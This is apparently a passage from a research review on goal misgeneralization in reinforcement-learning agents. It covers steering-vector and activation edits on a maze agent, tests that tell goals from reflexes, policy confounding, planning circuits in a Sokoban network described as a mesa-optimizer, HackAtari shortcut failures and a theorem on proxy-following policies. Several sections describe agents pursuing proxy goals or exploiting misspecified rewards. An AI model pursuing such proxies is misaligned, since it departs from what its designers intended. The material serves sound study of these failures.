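The edits worked best near the agent's usual route, from the bottom left to the top right. Targets further from this route had lower scores, and the agent was also harder to redirect in larger mazes. One researcher guessed, without calculating the rates, that edits in the largest mazes would succeed about half the time for targets at the top left and about 14 percent of the time for those at the bottom right. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right usually sent the agent to the top right instead. But edits raised the score at every distance from the route, compared with an unedited network.

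### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also altered all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at the starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behaviour. Their write-up gives the example of a layer with only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1).

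They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step. At the starting square, this restores the activations of a maze without cheese, but elsewhere it may not, because the activations change as the agent moves. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the agent somewhat incoherent instead, so the vector's effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

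Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular place, while adding it only adds a signal for cheese the network already detects. Two results support this. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, and subtracting a vector often made the agent behave exactly as it did with no cheese in the maze. In a few mazes the behaviour differed, so this explanation is incomplete.

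The researchers made a second vector by editing a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

### Several goals, or a drift with detours

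Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. Their project grew out of shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards. Each shard becomes more active in situations like those where it led to reward. On this view, the agent has a cheese shard and a corner shard, among others, and the cheese shard is strongest when the cheese is near the agent and near the top right, as it was in training.

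A sceptic could describe the same agent more simply, without competing goals. On this view, it moves towards the top right and turns aside for nearby cheese. That rule would have been enough in training, and it would explain why the agent often misses distant cheese.

The sceptic's version struggles to explain why the most predictive of the three distances is the one between the cheese and the corner. If only closeness to the agent mattered, that distance would make no difference. Yet in one maze the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the top right, and in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. The sceptic can reply that the attraction is stronger in the top right, but then the attraction depends on context, and the sceptic's description differs from the goal-based one in little except the word "goal".

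The redirection experiments show that the attraction to cheese is more than a fixed reaction to yellow pixels, because after an edit the agent can find its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty square. Part of the network evidently holds a location, and later parts use it to choose a route. But the edits work poorly for targets far from the usual route, as would be expected if the attraction only shifts the path the agent already tends to take. An agent with a full-strength goal of reaching the marked square should be able to reach the bottom right as well.

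A commenter on the first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, since it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. Another pointed out that different cheese-tracking channels seem to make the agent pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, edits to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. The commenter agreed that changing a belief can redirect an agent, but doubted that this would reliably control a smarter agent that made complicated plans.

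This objection seems right about the 11 channels, which behave like a record of the cheese's position. The agent's pursuit of the cheese must come from how later layers use that record. Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector also supports the objection, because an agent that can't see the cheese will stop pursuing it whatever its goals are.

The corner goal is less clear-cut than its name suggests. In one illustrated maze, the agent settles towards the bottom right instead of reaching the corner. Mini and colleagues wrote that they first dismissed such cases as exceptions because they expected to find exactly two goals, and later recognized this as a mistake. These cases don't fit a simple corner goal, but they don't clearly fit a steady drift to the top right either.

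Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested some of these possibilities on a maze agent from the same 2022 study. With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with over 80 percent probability, which could have been just a habit. So they built a maze in which the way to the top-right corner led left, while another path led up. The agent went left with 96 percent probability, which suggests that it was finding a route to the corner rather than moving up out of habit.

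They then tested whether the agent goes to the corner first and then turns to the cheese. They started the agent in the top right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. It moved left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10 percent, and down with a probability of about 51 percent. So reaching the corner did not make the agent search for distant cheese, but the agent also showed little tendency to stay there. Each of these tests used a single maze, so they show what the agent can do, but not how often it does it.

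### From a location to a move

The 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examined the last convolutional layer, where the network is closer to choosing a move. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which made the path to the cheese lead up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was far more active in the maze where the path led up. Other channels seemed to stand for right, left or down.

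The author then took large mazes in which channel 121 was strongly active at the decision square, 1,000 with cheese in the training region and 1,000 with cheese elsewhere. In the first group, the cheese was upwards in 99.5 percent of mazes, and the agent nearly always went up. In the second, the cheese was upwards in only 39 percent and the corner was upwards in the other 61 percent, but the agent still went up in 95 percent. The last part of the network apparently still responded to the signal by moving the agent up, although the signal now pointed to the corner more often than to the cheese.

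This helps explain how an agent can stay skilled and still go to the wrong place. The signal still led to coherent moves along a real path, but it no longer reliably marked the path to the cheese. The author acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the decision squares in the first group were closer on average to both the cheese and the corner.

To check that the channel influenced the agent, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but not that it serves a corner goal, because weakening any upward tendency should help an agent find cheese at the bottom. The author proposes that many such components push for different moves and that the strongest combined push wins. A commenter recognized this as shard theory's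 picture of an agent, but a drift and an attraction to nearby cheese could add up in the same way.

The network's design may also help explain why the agent neglects distant cheese. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short way across the image, and the author found that strong activations in channel 121 occurred only around the agent's position. Information about distant cheese would have to cross more of the grid to affect them. What looks like a goal switching off could therefore partly be a signal that arrives weakly or not at all. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

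### Plans, maps and robots

Later work on other agents has looked for plans as well as targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied how internal plans form in trained agents and intervened on those plans to encourage better play. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. An agent that plans a route does more than react to whatever is nearby, but its route could still lead to the wrong place.

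*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for a map inside a language model that moved around grids. The researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to read the positions of the agent and its goal from the model's activations. The probes became less accurate as the grids grew, but on 15-by-15 grids their estimates were still less than two squares off on average. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes, as Mini and colleagues did with channel 55. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the same kind of test to robots that follow written instructions, holding an internal feature at a large value while the policy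 runs.

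## 2023 to 2025: habits, plans and the difference between a goal and a reflex

An agent that runs past a coin to the wall may be trying to reach the end of the level, or it may only be following a stimulus-response rule, a fixed reaction to what is on the screen. Only an agent with a goal would reach it another way if something blocked its path. The two kinds of agent look the same as long as the usual reaction works.

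Psychologists have the same problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or it may press out of habit. To find out, experimenters make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then watch whether it still presses the lever when no food comes. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a rat pursuing the food should stop, while one acting out of habit should carry on because nothing has made pressing less attractive. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

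These tests need some adapting for trained networks. The CoinRun agent does not learn during a test or receive its reward as an input, so it cannot find out that something has lost its value. A fair test has to change something the agent can see, and the agent must be capable of the right response.

### Four tests

| Test | Sign of a goal | Sign of a reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | The agent takes another way to the target, even one that first leads away from it | It keeps pushing against the obstacle or loses its way |
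| Change what the usual action does | It drops the action once this no longer brings it closer to the target | It repeats the action anyway |
| Offer rival targets at varying distances | It makes detours for a target, and fewer of them as they get longer | It takes the same path wherever the targets are |
| Edit the target's location inside the network | It finds a route to the new location | No edit moves the target, and edits only disrupt the agent or nudge it one way |

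None of these is conclusive alone. An agent may fail to get round an obstacle because it lacks the skill, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns against concluding from such failures that the agent has no goal. A large enough collection of reflexes could also get an agent round many obstacles.

The tests also work only where having the goal changes the best move. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes an imaginary mouse in a grid with a black hole, where every direction leads into the hole. Every move is then a perfect way to reach the hole, so the mouse's movements cannot show whether it was aiming for it.

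### The runner and the maze agent

The CoinRun agent has passed none of the four tests. It gets past crates and monsters, but it practised this in training, and its levels run from left to right, so it rarely has to turn back. A better test would be a level where the only way to the end first leads left. The clearest result came from changing what the usual action does. When moving right carried the agent through the wall, it kept going. This is evidence against the agent having a goal of being at the wall, but it is consistent with a goal of getting as far right as possible.

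Reversing the controls would be an unfair test of that second goal, because this agent has no memory and could not tell that pressing "right" was now taking it left. A coin could serve as a rival target, but the agent rarely went out of its way for one. Nobody has found an editable representation of a destination in its actor. The simplest description that fits is "go right and get past whatever is in the way", a rule that takes a lot of skill to carry out but needs no destination.

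The maze agent does better. It finds its way round walls, and in Trim and Grayston's test it went left to get to the top right corner. Its choice between cheese and corner varied with their distances, and Mini and colleagues could partly redirect it by editing one activation. None of these experiments changed what its moves did.

It is also unclear whether the maze agent weighs its targets against each other or adds up separate pushes toward each one. An example from Abel and Ho shows how the resulting behavior could differ. In one situation, a rat's best route to a large cheese passes a small blue cheese on one side. In another, it passes a small pink cheese on the other side. A rat that averaged the two routes would walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small cheeses, whereas a rat that combined the two goals and then chose a route would collect all three. Mazes with several cheeses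 could test which of these the maze agent does.

### How an agent's own route creates a habit

In CoinRun, the designers put the proxy into the levels by always placing the coin at the end. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create a misleading cue itself, through what they call policy confounding. Once the agent settles on a route, it sees some things only in certain circumstances, so a cue irrelevant to the task may start to predict reward.

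Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to walk to the far end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, a penalty of 1 for reaching the other, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it apparently has to remember the colour all the way. It can, because the network's input includes the agent's last ten observations.

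A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, you can tell the signal from its location, so the agent can forget the colour without losing reward.

A small calculation shows how the pressure to remember fades. Suppose that the agent takes the path matching the signal with probability p. If it then forgets the signal and goes to the goal at the end of its path, it earns p − (1 − p) on average, leaving out the cost of steps. If it remembers the signal, it earns 1. Remembering is therefore worth

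1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p)

Early in training, when the agent picks a path at random, p is 0.5 and remembering is worth one point. The value of remembering falls to 0.1 when p reaches 0.95, and to 0.002 at 0.999. By then, training barely penalizes a network that ignores the signal.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and regularly tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which made them slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembered the signal could still have reached the correct goal. The return, averaged over ten training runs, first rose in both versions, although the agents never trained on ice. Then, as the agents settled on their routes, the return in the icy maze fell.

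To check the cause, the researchers changed the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much this altered the agent's choice of move at each location. At the start of training, the change had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right of the maze, near the goals, so the agents had learned to use the signal where they needed it. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting square had grown.

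Animals show a similar pattern. The longer they have trained, the more slowly they adjust when experimenters weaken the link between an action and its reward. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reproduces this effect in a computer model. The parallel is loose because the animals, unlike the maze agents, can learn during the test.

The curves show only returns, not whether agents that slipped on the ice walked on to the wrong goal. If they did, it would look like goal misgeneralization. The agents may have a habit of going to whichever goal lies at the end of their path, or they may still be aiming for the goal that matches the signal but be wrong about what the signal was.

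Suau and colleagues found the same fall in two other small grid worlds. In one, Key2Door, the agent had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, but it could not see whether it held the key. When it started near the door, it relied on its location and acted as if it already had the key.

Deep Q-network agents kept solving all three tasks because they learned from a store of past experience that included many earlier routes. They coped with the ice when the store held the last 100,000 experiences, but their performance fell when it held only the last 10,000. PPO agents no longer got worse in the icy maze when a random action replaced their choice 20 percent of the time. Random actions did not help in Key2Door, probably because a few random moves seldom take an agent all the way to the door without the key.

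These are very simple worlds, and the researchers leave open how often the problem arises in realistic ones. Policy confounding does not explain the CoinRun result, where the coin lay at the end whatever route the agent took. But because of policy confounding, designers could inspect every training level, find no proxy, and still get an agent that relies on one.

### Giving rare experience more weight

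Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that a standard part of many training methods works against such habits. The advantage of an action is the return that follows it minus the critic's estimate for that situation. If a network treats several situations as the same, perhaps because it looks only at location, the critic's estimate is an average over all of them. Suau shows that the advantage of taking a particular action in a particular situation is then

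(1 − P) × (Q − Q′)

Here P is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among those the network lumps together, Q is its expected return, and Q′ is the average return of the other combinations. The first factor gets closer to 1 as the combination gets rarer.

Suppose an agent in front of the door in Key2Door looks only at its location. In 99 of 100 visits, it moves right with the key and gets a reward of 1. In the other visit, it moves right without the key and gets nothing. The critic estimates a return of 0.99, so each visit with the key has an advantage of 0.01 and the visit without it has an advantage of −0.99. Over the 100 visits, these advantages add up to 0.99 and −0.99, so the two kinds of visit push the policy equally hard in opposite directions. If training used the plain returns instead, the totals would be 99 and 0, and the visit without the key would have no effect.

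In three simple environments, agents trained on plain action values failed when they left their usual routes, and agents trained on advantages did not. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, where PPO agents formed habits even though PPO also uses advantages. One partial explanation may be that the extra weight helps only if the rare cases appear. PPO learns from small batches of recent experience, 32 samples each in the 2023 experiments, and a batch may contain no rare cases. Suau found that the batch size, and whether training rescales the advantages within each batch, can strongly affect which cues the network learns to use.

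### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have traditionally linked habits to model-free learning, in which the agent is given no model for predicting the results of its actions, and goal-directed behaviour to model-based planning. More recent accounts question this view and link habits to repetition instead, according to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026). A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban gives another reason to doubt it, because the network learned to plan through model-free training.

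In Sokoban the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has no built-in planner, but it has a memory and goes through three rounds of internal calculation before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues say that the network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

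The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

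To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. The agent normally takes the short one. The researchers altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route read as the agent's next direction. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

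| Edited plan | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers. Unlike the edits to the maze agent, these changed the route but not the destination.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design on harder, ordinary levels. They could predict over 90 percent of box moves from its activations 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3 percent of the time on average, or 82.5 percent if changing the push to any of the three other directions counted as a success. Once the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the inferior plan and made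 a better one, as one would expect of an agent with a goal.

They also tried to change which target the agent would fill next, which comes closest to the test of editing the target. This worked only 4.6 percent of the time, or 13.2 percent in the best case. Their probe for the next target was also the least accurate of the four they tested in this way, so they may not have found where the network stores this information. Either way, researchers have changed this agent's routes much more successfully than its targets.

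A 2025 study by an overlapping team, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes how the network builds its plans. Certain channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high activation on a square means a box or the agent will leave it in that direction. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and at the targets and extends them towards each other, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If there are two possible paths for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

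When the researchers wiped the contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The channels do not record how long a path is, although the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. The network tends to choose the shorter path because that path connects first, and the researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one.

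The 2025 team concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that searches for ways to meet an objective of its own. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had thought, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 team did find competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them. But the network prefers short paths because they connect first, which is quite different from having the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues described.

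None of the three teams tested a shifted goal in their main experiments. They gave the agent larger boards, extra boxes and walls that appeared during play, but the task was still to push boxes onto targets, and no proxy goal conflicted with it. The 2025 team did find a mismatch between the network's internal values and its reward, which it calls benign, because the internal values leave out the cost of steps. The studies therefore show that the agent has internal mechanisms for pursuing a goal, but they don't show that it pursues a proxy. Someone could test for this by training the agent with every target in the same part of the board, then moving the targets and reading its plans.

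### Does a goal have to be inside the agent?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this affects what counts as a goal. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour alone. For their examples, they required the agent to do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. By this standard the CoinRun agent has a goal, because it is very good at getting to the right-hand end.

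Abel and Ho describe goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with knowledge and with other goals, though they do not offer this as a strict definition. The CoinRun agent has shown little sign of having a goal in this sense, but the Sokoban agent comes much closer.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds problems with both views. Behaviour rarely shows exactly which goal an agent has. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted simply to win, or to win in under an hour. Looking inside the agent doesn't remove this difficulty, and it adds the assumption that each goal corresponds to a distinct internal state. The paper points to one improvement, a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do and then how far it uses those abilities for a given task. This would help distinguish an agent that cannot get round an obstacle from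 one that has no reason to.

Both views predict that the agent will run past the coin in levels like the ones already tested. They predict different behaviour when the agent's usual behaviour stops working. For example, a CoinRun level could have a high fence just before the end, and a gate some way back to the left that leads round it. An agent that is trying to reach the end, and has the skill to turn back, would find the gate and finish at the wall without the coin. An agent that only goes right would jump at the fence until time ran out. Experimenters would record goal misgeneralization in the first case and a capability failure in the second, even if the two agents had behaved identically in every earlier test.

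## 2025: agents tested on easier versions of Atari games

An agent's score may fall in an altered game simply because the game has become harder. The altered games of 2017 to 2020 often didn't rule this out. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to do so by altering Atari games in ways that should make them easier. If people do as well or better in the altered version, difficulty can't explain why an agent does worse.

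Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations of about 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers change a game by overwriting numbers in its memory while it runs. In Freeway, for example, they can stop all the cars that the chicken has to get past.

The main test used 32 variations of 17 of the games, with one to four per game. The agents trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and then played 30 episodes of each version without further learning.

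### Did people find the games easier?

The researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The results are based on these 128, although the paper gives the number of participants as 134 in one place.

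The average human score rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. Blüml and colleagues treat all 15 variations as simplifications, but that is doubtful for these two. The evidence that the variation made the game easier is also weak in some other games. In Breakout, for example, the average rose only from 8.4 to 10.3, well within the margin of error.

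Scores can also rise because a game awards more points for the same play. In the altered version of Asterix, random moves earned 2,063 points instead of 219, so higher-value objects probably explain part of the increase in people's scores from 1,358 to 20,384.

The comparison favours people in several ways. They all played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the test. They could also read the game's aim, and the sample instructions for Freeway mention that the cars have stopped. An agent had only the reward to learn from. These advantages matter little for judging whether the altered games are still playable, but they matter more for the claim in the paper's title.

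### How far the agents' scores fell

Blüml and colleagues tested six training methods: PPO, DQN, three later variants of DQN, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. All six did worse overall in the variations. The table shows some of the average scores, with the original game first and the variation second. Each average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

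| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent's paddle freezes after each return | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turned red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
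| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

People were far worse than the agents at most of the original games, and in Pong the agents' scores fell only to about the human level. But in this study, the changes disrupted the agents' play and not people's.

IMPALA handled the easier versions best of the six agents, but its performance, measured as its lead over random moves, still fell by more than 50 percent in 10 of the 15 games. One of these is apparently Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 in the easier version, but random moves scored 90.

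Even so, IMPALA's average over all the variations stayed above the level that professional game testers had reached on the original games. Its scores varied widely, with zero in the easier versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, and more than 16 times the professional score in Star Gunner.

### Reading the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and a player scores when the other misses. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured both heights over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

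The researchers noticed this behavior because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It calculates distances and other relations between objects, and a decision tree uses them to choose a move. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

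To find out whether ordinary deep agents did the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both kinds of agent then played about as well as if they were moving at random. Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice. The deep agents' maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that played sensibly, so they had not revealed this weakness.

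In another version, the opponent's paddle freezes when it returns the ball and moves again only after the agent has hit the ball. Its position is therefore misleading while the agent is preparing to return the ball. Suppose the ball leaves the opponent at a height of 60 pixels and reaches the agent's side at 120. Normally the opponent's paddle would have followed the ball to about 120, but in this version it stays at 60. The agent's paddle is only 16 pixels tall, so if the agent lines it up with the opponent's, the agent will miss the ball.

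The frozen paddle doesn't make Pong any harder to learn. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari*, an earlier paper on the collection, that PPO agents trained on the normal game scored −12.6 against the frozen paddle, while those trained against it scored 18.1. The readable agent can also learn to play well without seeing the opponent. When the researchers retrained it without the opponent in its input, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

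Some agents rely on the paddle much less. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the score of PPO agents that saw the game's objects without the background fell from 18 to 12. So an agent can learn the shortcut in this game but doesn't have to.

### A proxy cue is different from a proxy goal

The Pong agent seems to have a proxy cue rather than a proxy goal, although both 2024 papers present the result as a case of goal misgeneralization, like the agent that runs past the coin. A proxy cue is information that an agent uses in place of the information that matters. The Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. When the cue fails, the agent misses the ball and accomplishes nothing else, which makes this a capability failure. The CoinRun agent, in contrast, still gets skilfully to the end of the level after the coin has moved.

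The way agents win at Pong supports this reading. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the opponent easily returns a ball hit with the middle of the paddle, so the agent has to hit it with one of the three-pixel-wide edges. An agent that wins nearly every point must be placing its paddle precisely in relation to the ball, because keeping the two paddles level wouldn't be enough.

Someone could still describe the agent's goal as following the opponent. A definition of goals based only on behaviour might allow that description if the agent lined up perfectly with the frozen paddle every time. Recording the positions of both paddles would show what the agent does, but the published results are scores. TU Darmstadt's web page about the project, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, adds only that the agents choose counterintuitive actions.

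An agent that relies on a proxy cue may competently pursue the wrong goal instead of breaking down. In the maze experiments on policy confounding, agents learned to use their own location as a cue for which goal to visit. If an agent slips onto the other path, it could follow this cue and navigate competently to the wrong goal. Whether an agent breaks down may depend on how much of its skill relies on the cue. The maze agent needs the cue for one decision, whereas the Pong agent needs it to position its paddle for every shot.

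### Kangaroo: a wrong goal that the reward encourages

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and has to climb to her joey at the top while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. Trained agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. This looks more like pursuing a proxy goal than anything agents do in Pong, because they are good at punching monkeys.

However, the game awards points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting them brings 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the game's manual. The PPO agents in the 2025 study averaged 13,525 points, over four times the professional score. They were doing what the reward encouraged, so their behavior is an example of reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. The concept-bottleneck paper also classifies it as reward misspecification and treats it separately from Pong.

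The reward may be only part of the explanation, because the joey is also hard to find by trial and error. PPO agents trained without monkeys or coconuts still scored zero, although agents that started on a randomly chosen floor did learn to reach the joey. The readable agents completed the level once the researchers rewarded them for getting closer to the joey. They averaged 4,050 points with this extra reward, compared with 2,777 for readable agents without it. Some agents may therefore stay with the monkeys because they never discover anything better. That would be a failure to explore, and it happens in the original game, so an unfamiliar situation doesn't cause it.

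### Sorting the failures

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. The agents' scores show that they depend on details people don't need, but don't show whether a failing agent has lost its skill or kept it and pursued a different goal. The appendices describe the games and the changes in detail but contain little about what the agents did.

The zeros in Kangaroo and Seaquest are especially hard to interpret. In Seaquest the player commands a submarine, and agents usually shoot enemies until their oxygen runs out. Without enemies, the only way to score is to rescue six divers, which PPO agents failed to learn even when they trained on that version. An agent that skilfully patrolled for enemies and one that drifted aimlessly would therefore both score zero. The same is true in Kangaroo when there are no monkeys to punch.

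In one variation of River Raid, shooting a fuel depot subtracts 80 points instead of adding points. The PPO agents' score fell from 16,186 to 7,972, which could happen even if they played exactly as before. The researchers had changed what counted as success, and the agents had not been trained under the new scoring.

Other results are easier to classify. In Breakout, the PPO agents scored 413 when all the bricks were turned red, close to their usual 391. When the paddle and ball were turned red, they scored only 4, which means they hardly ever returned the ball. This capability failure fits the earlier evidence that agents break down when a change disrupts information their skills rely on. Boxing looks similar, since agents that normally won easily landed no more punches than they took once their own boxer was red.

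In Freeway, a score of zero means the chicken never crossed a road full of parked cars. It may have been waiting for gaps that no longer opened. That is probably a capability failure too, although a chicken that stays put could also be competently avoiding cars. The PPO agents did much better in another variation, where the cars apparently stop at the edge of the road. They crossed 39 times there, compared with 8 in the version in the table. The IMPALA agents did worse there, with 11 crossings compared with 35. The effects of such small changes to the game would be hard to predict from what people find easy.

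Delfosse and colleagues inferred that PPO agents playing Ms. Pac-Man follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. Their agents scored 2,312 in the familiar maze and 456 in a new one, while agents trained in the new maze scored 2,228. Following a memorized route that no longer fits the walls would be another capability failure, but this explanation is also based on scores.

The failures that can be sorted are therefore mostly breakdowns, and none is a clear case of an agent pursuing a proxy goal despite a correct reward. This fits the idea that skills carry over only after varied training, since each of these agents had trained on a single version of its game. It doesn't show that proxy goals are rare, because few of the variations separate an intended goal from a plausible proxy the way moving the coin does. A study that sought out such variations could find a very different mixture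 of failures.

Other researchers have since taken up the approach. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original Atari games and also tests them on HackAtari versions of those games. *JAXtari* (2026) introduces rebuilt Atari-style games that researchers can edit directly and that represent each object explicitly. This should make it easier to record where an agent puts its paddle in Pong, or whether an agent playing Kangaroo climbs, waits or keeps punching when the monkeys are removed.

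## 2025: how rare a correcting situation must be before agents learn the proxy

Few of the changes to Atari games separated an intended goal from a plausible proxy. In July 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues published experiments with mazes designed to separate the two. They wanted to know how often an agent must encounter distinguishing levels, where the two goals require different behaviour, before it learns the intended one. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels had made agents pursue the proxy much less often, but nobody had tried smaller percentages.

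### When a proxy follower counts as well trained

The researchers describe the change from training to deployment, when the agent goes into use, with three numbers:

- α (alpha) is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.
- β (beta) is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing, and is larger than α.
- C is a loss. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return by more than C.

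They call this a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0, so training hardly ever penalizes the proxy, and β is close to 1.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so a policy counts as well trained if its average return on the training levels is within ε (epsilon) of the maximum. All returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, at least one well-trained policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than β × C there.

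To prove this, the researchers construct a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels the policy loses no return, because whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, the entire return. These levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss in training is at most α, which is within the slack. In deployment, the policy's loss exceeds C in a share β of the levels.

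Suppose ε and α are both 0.01. A policy that follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in training, so it counts as well trained. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A policy that always pursues the intended goal also counts as well trained, and which of the two an agent learns depends on inductive bias, which the theory does not cover. A proxy follower can also count as well trained when α is above ε. For example, if following the proxy lowers the return by only 0.2 in each distinguishing level, a proxy follower still qualifies when ε is 0.01 and α is as high as 0.05.

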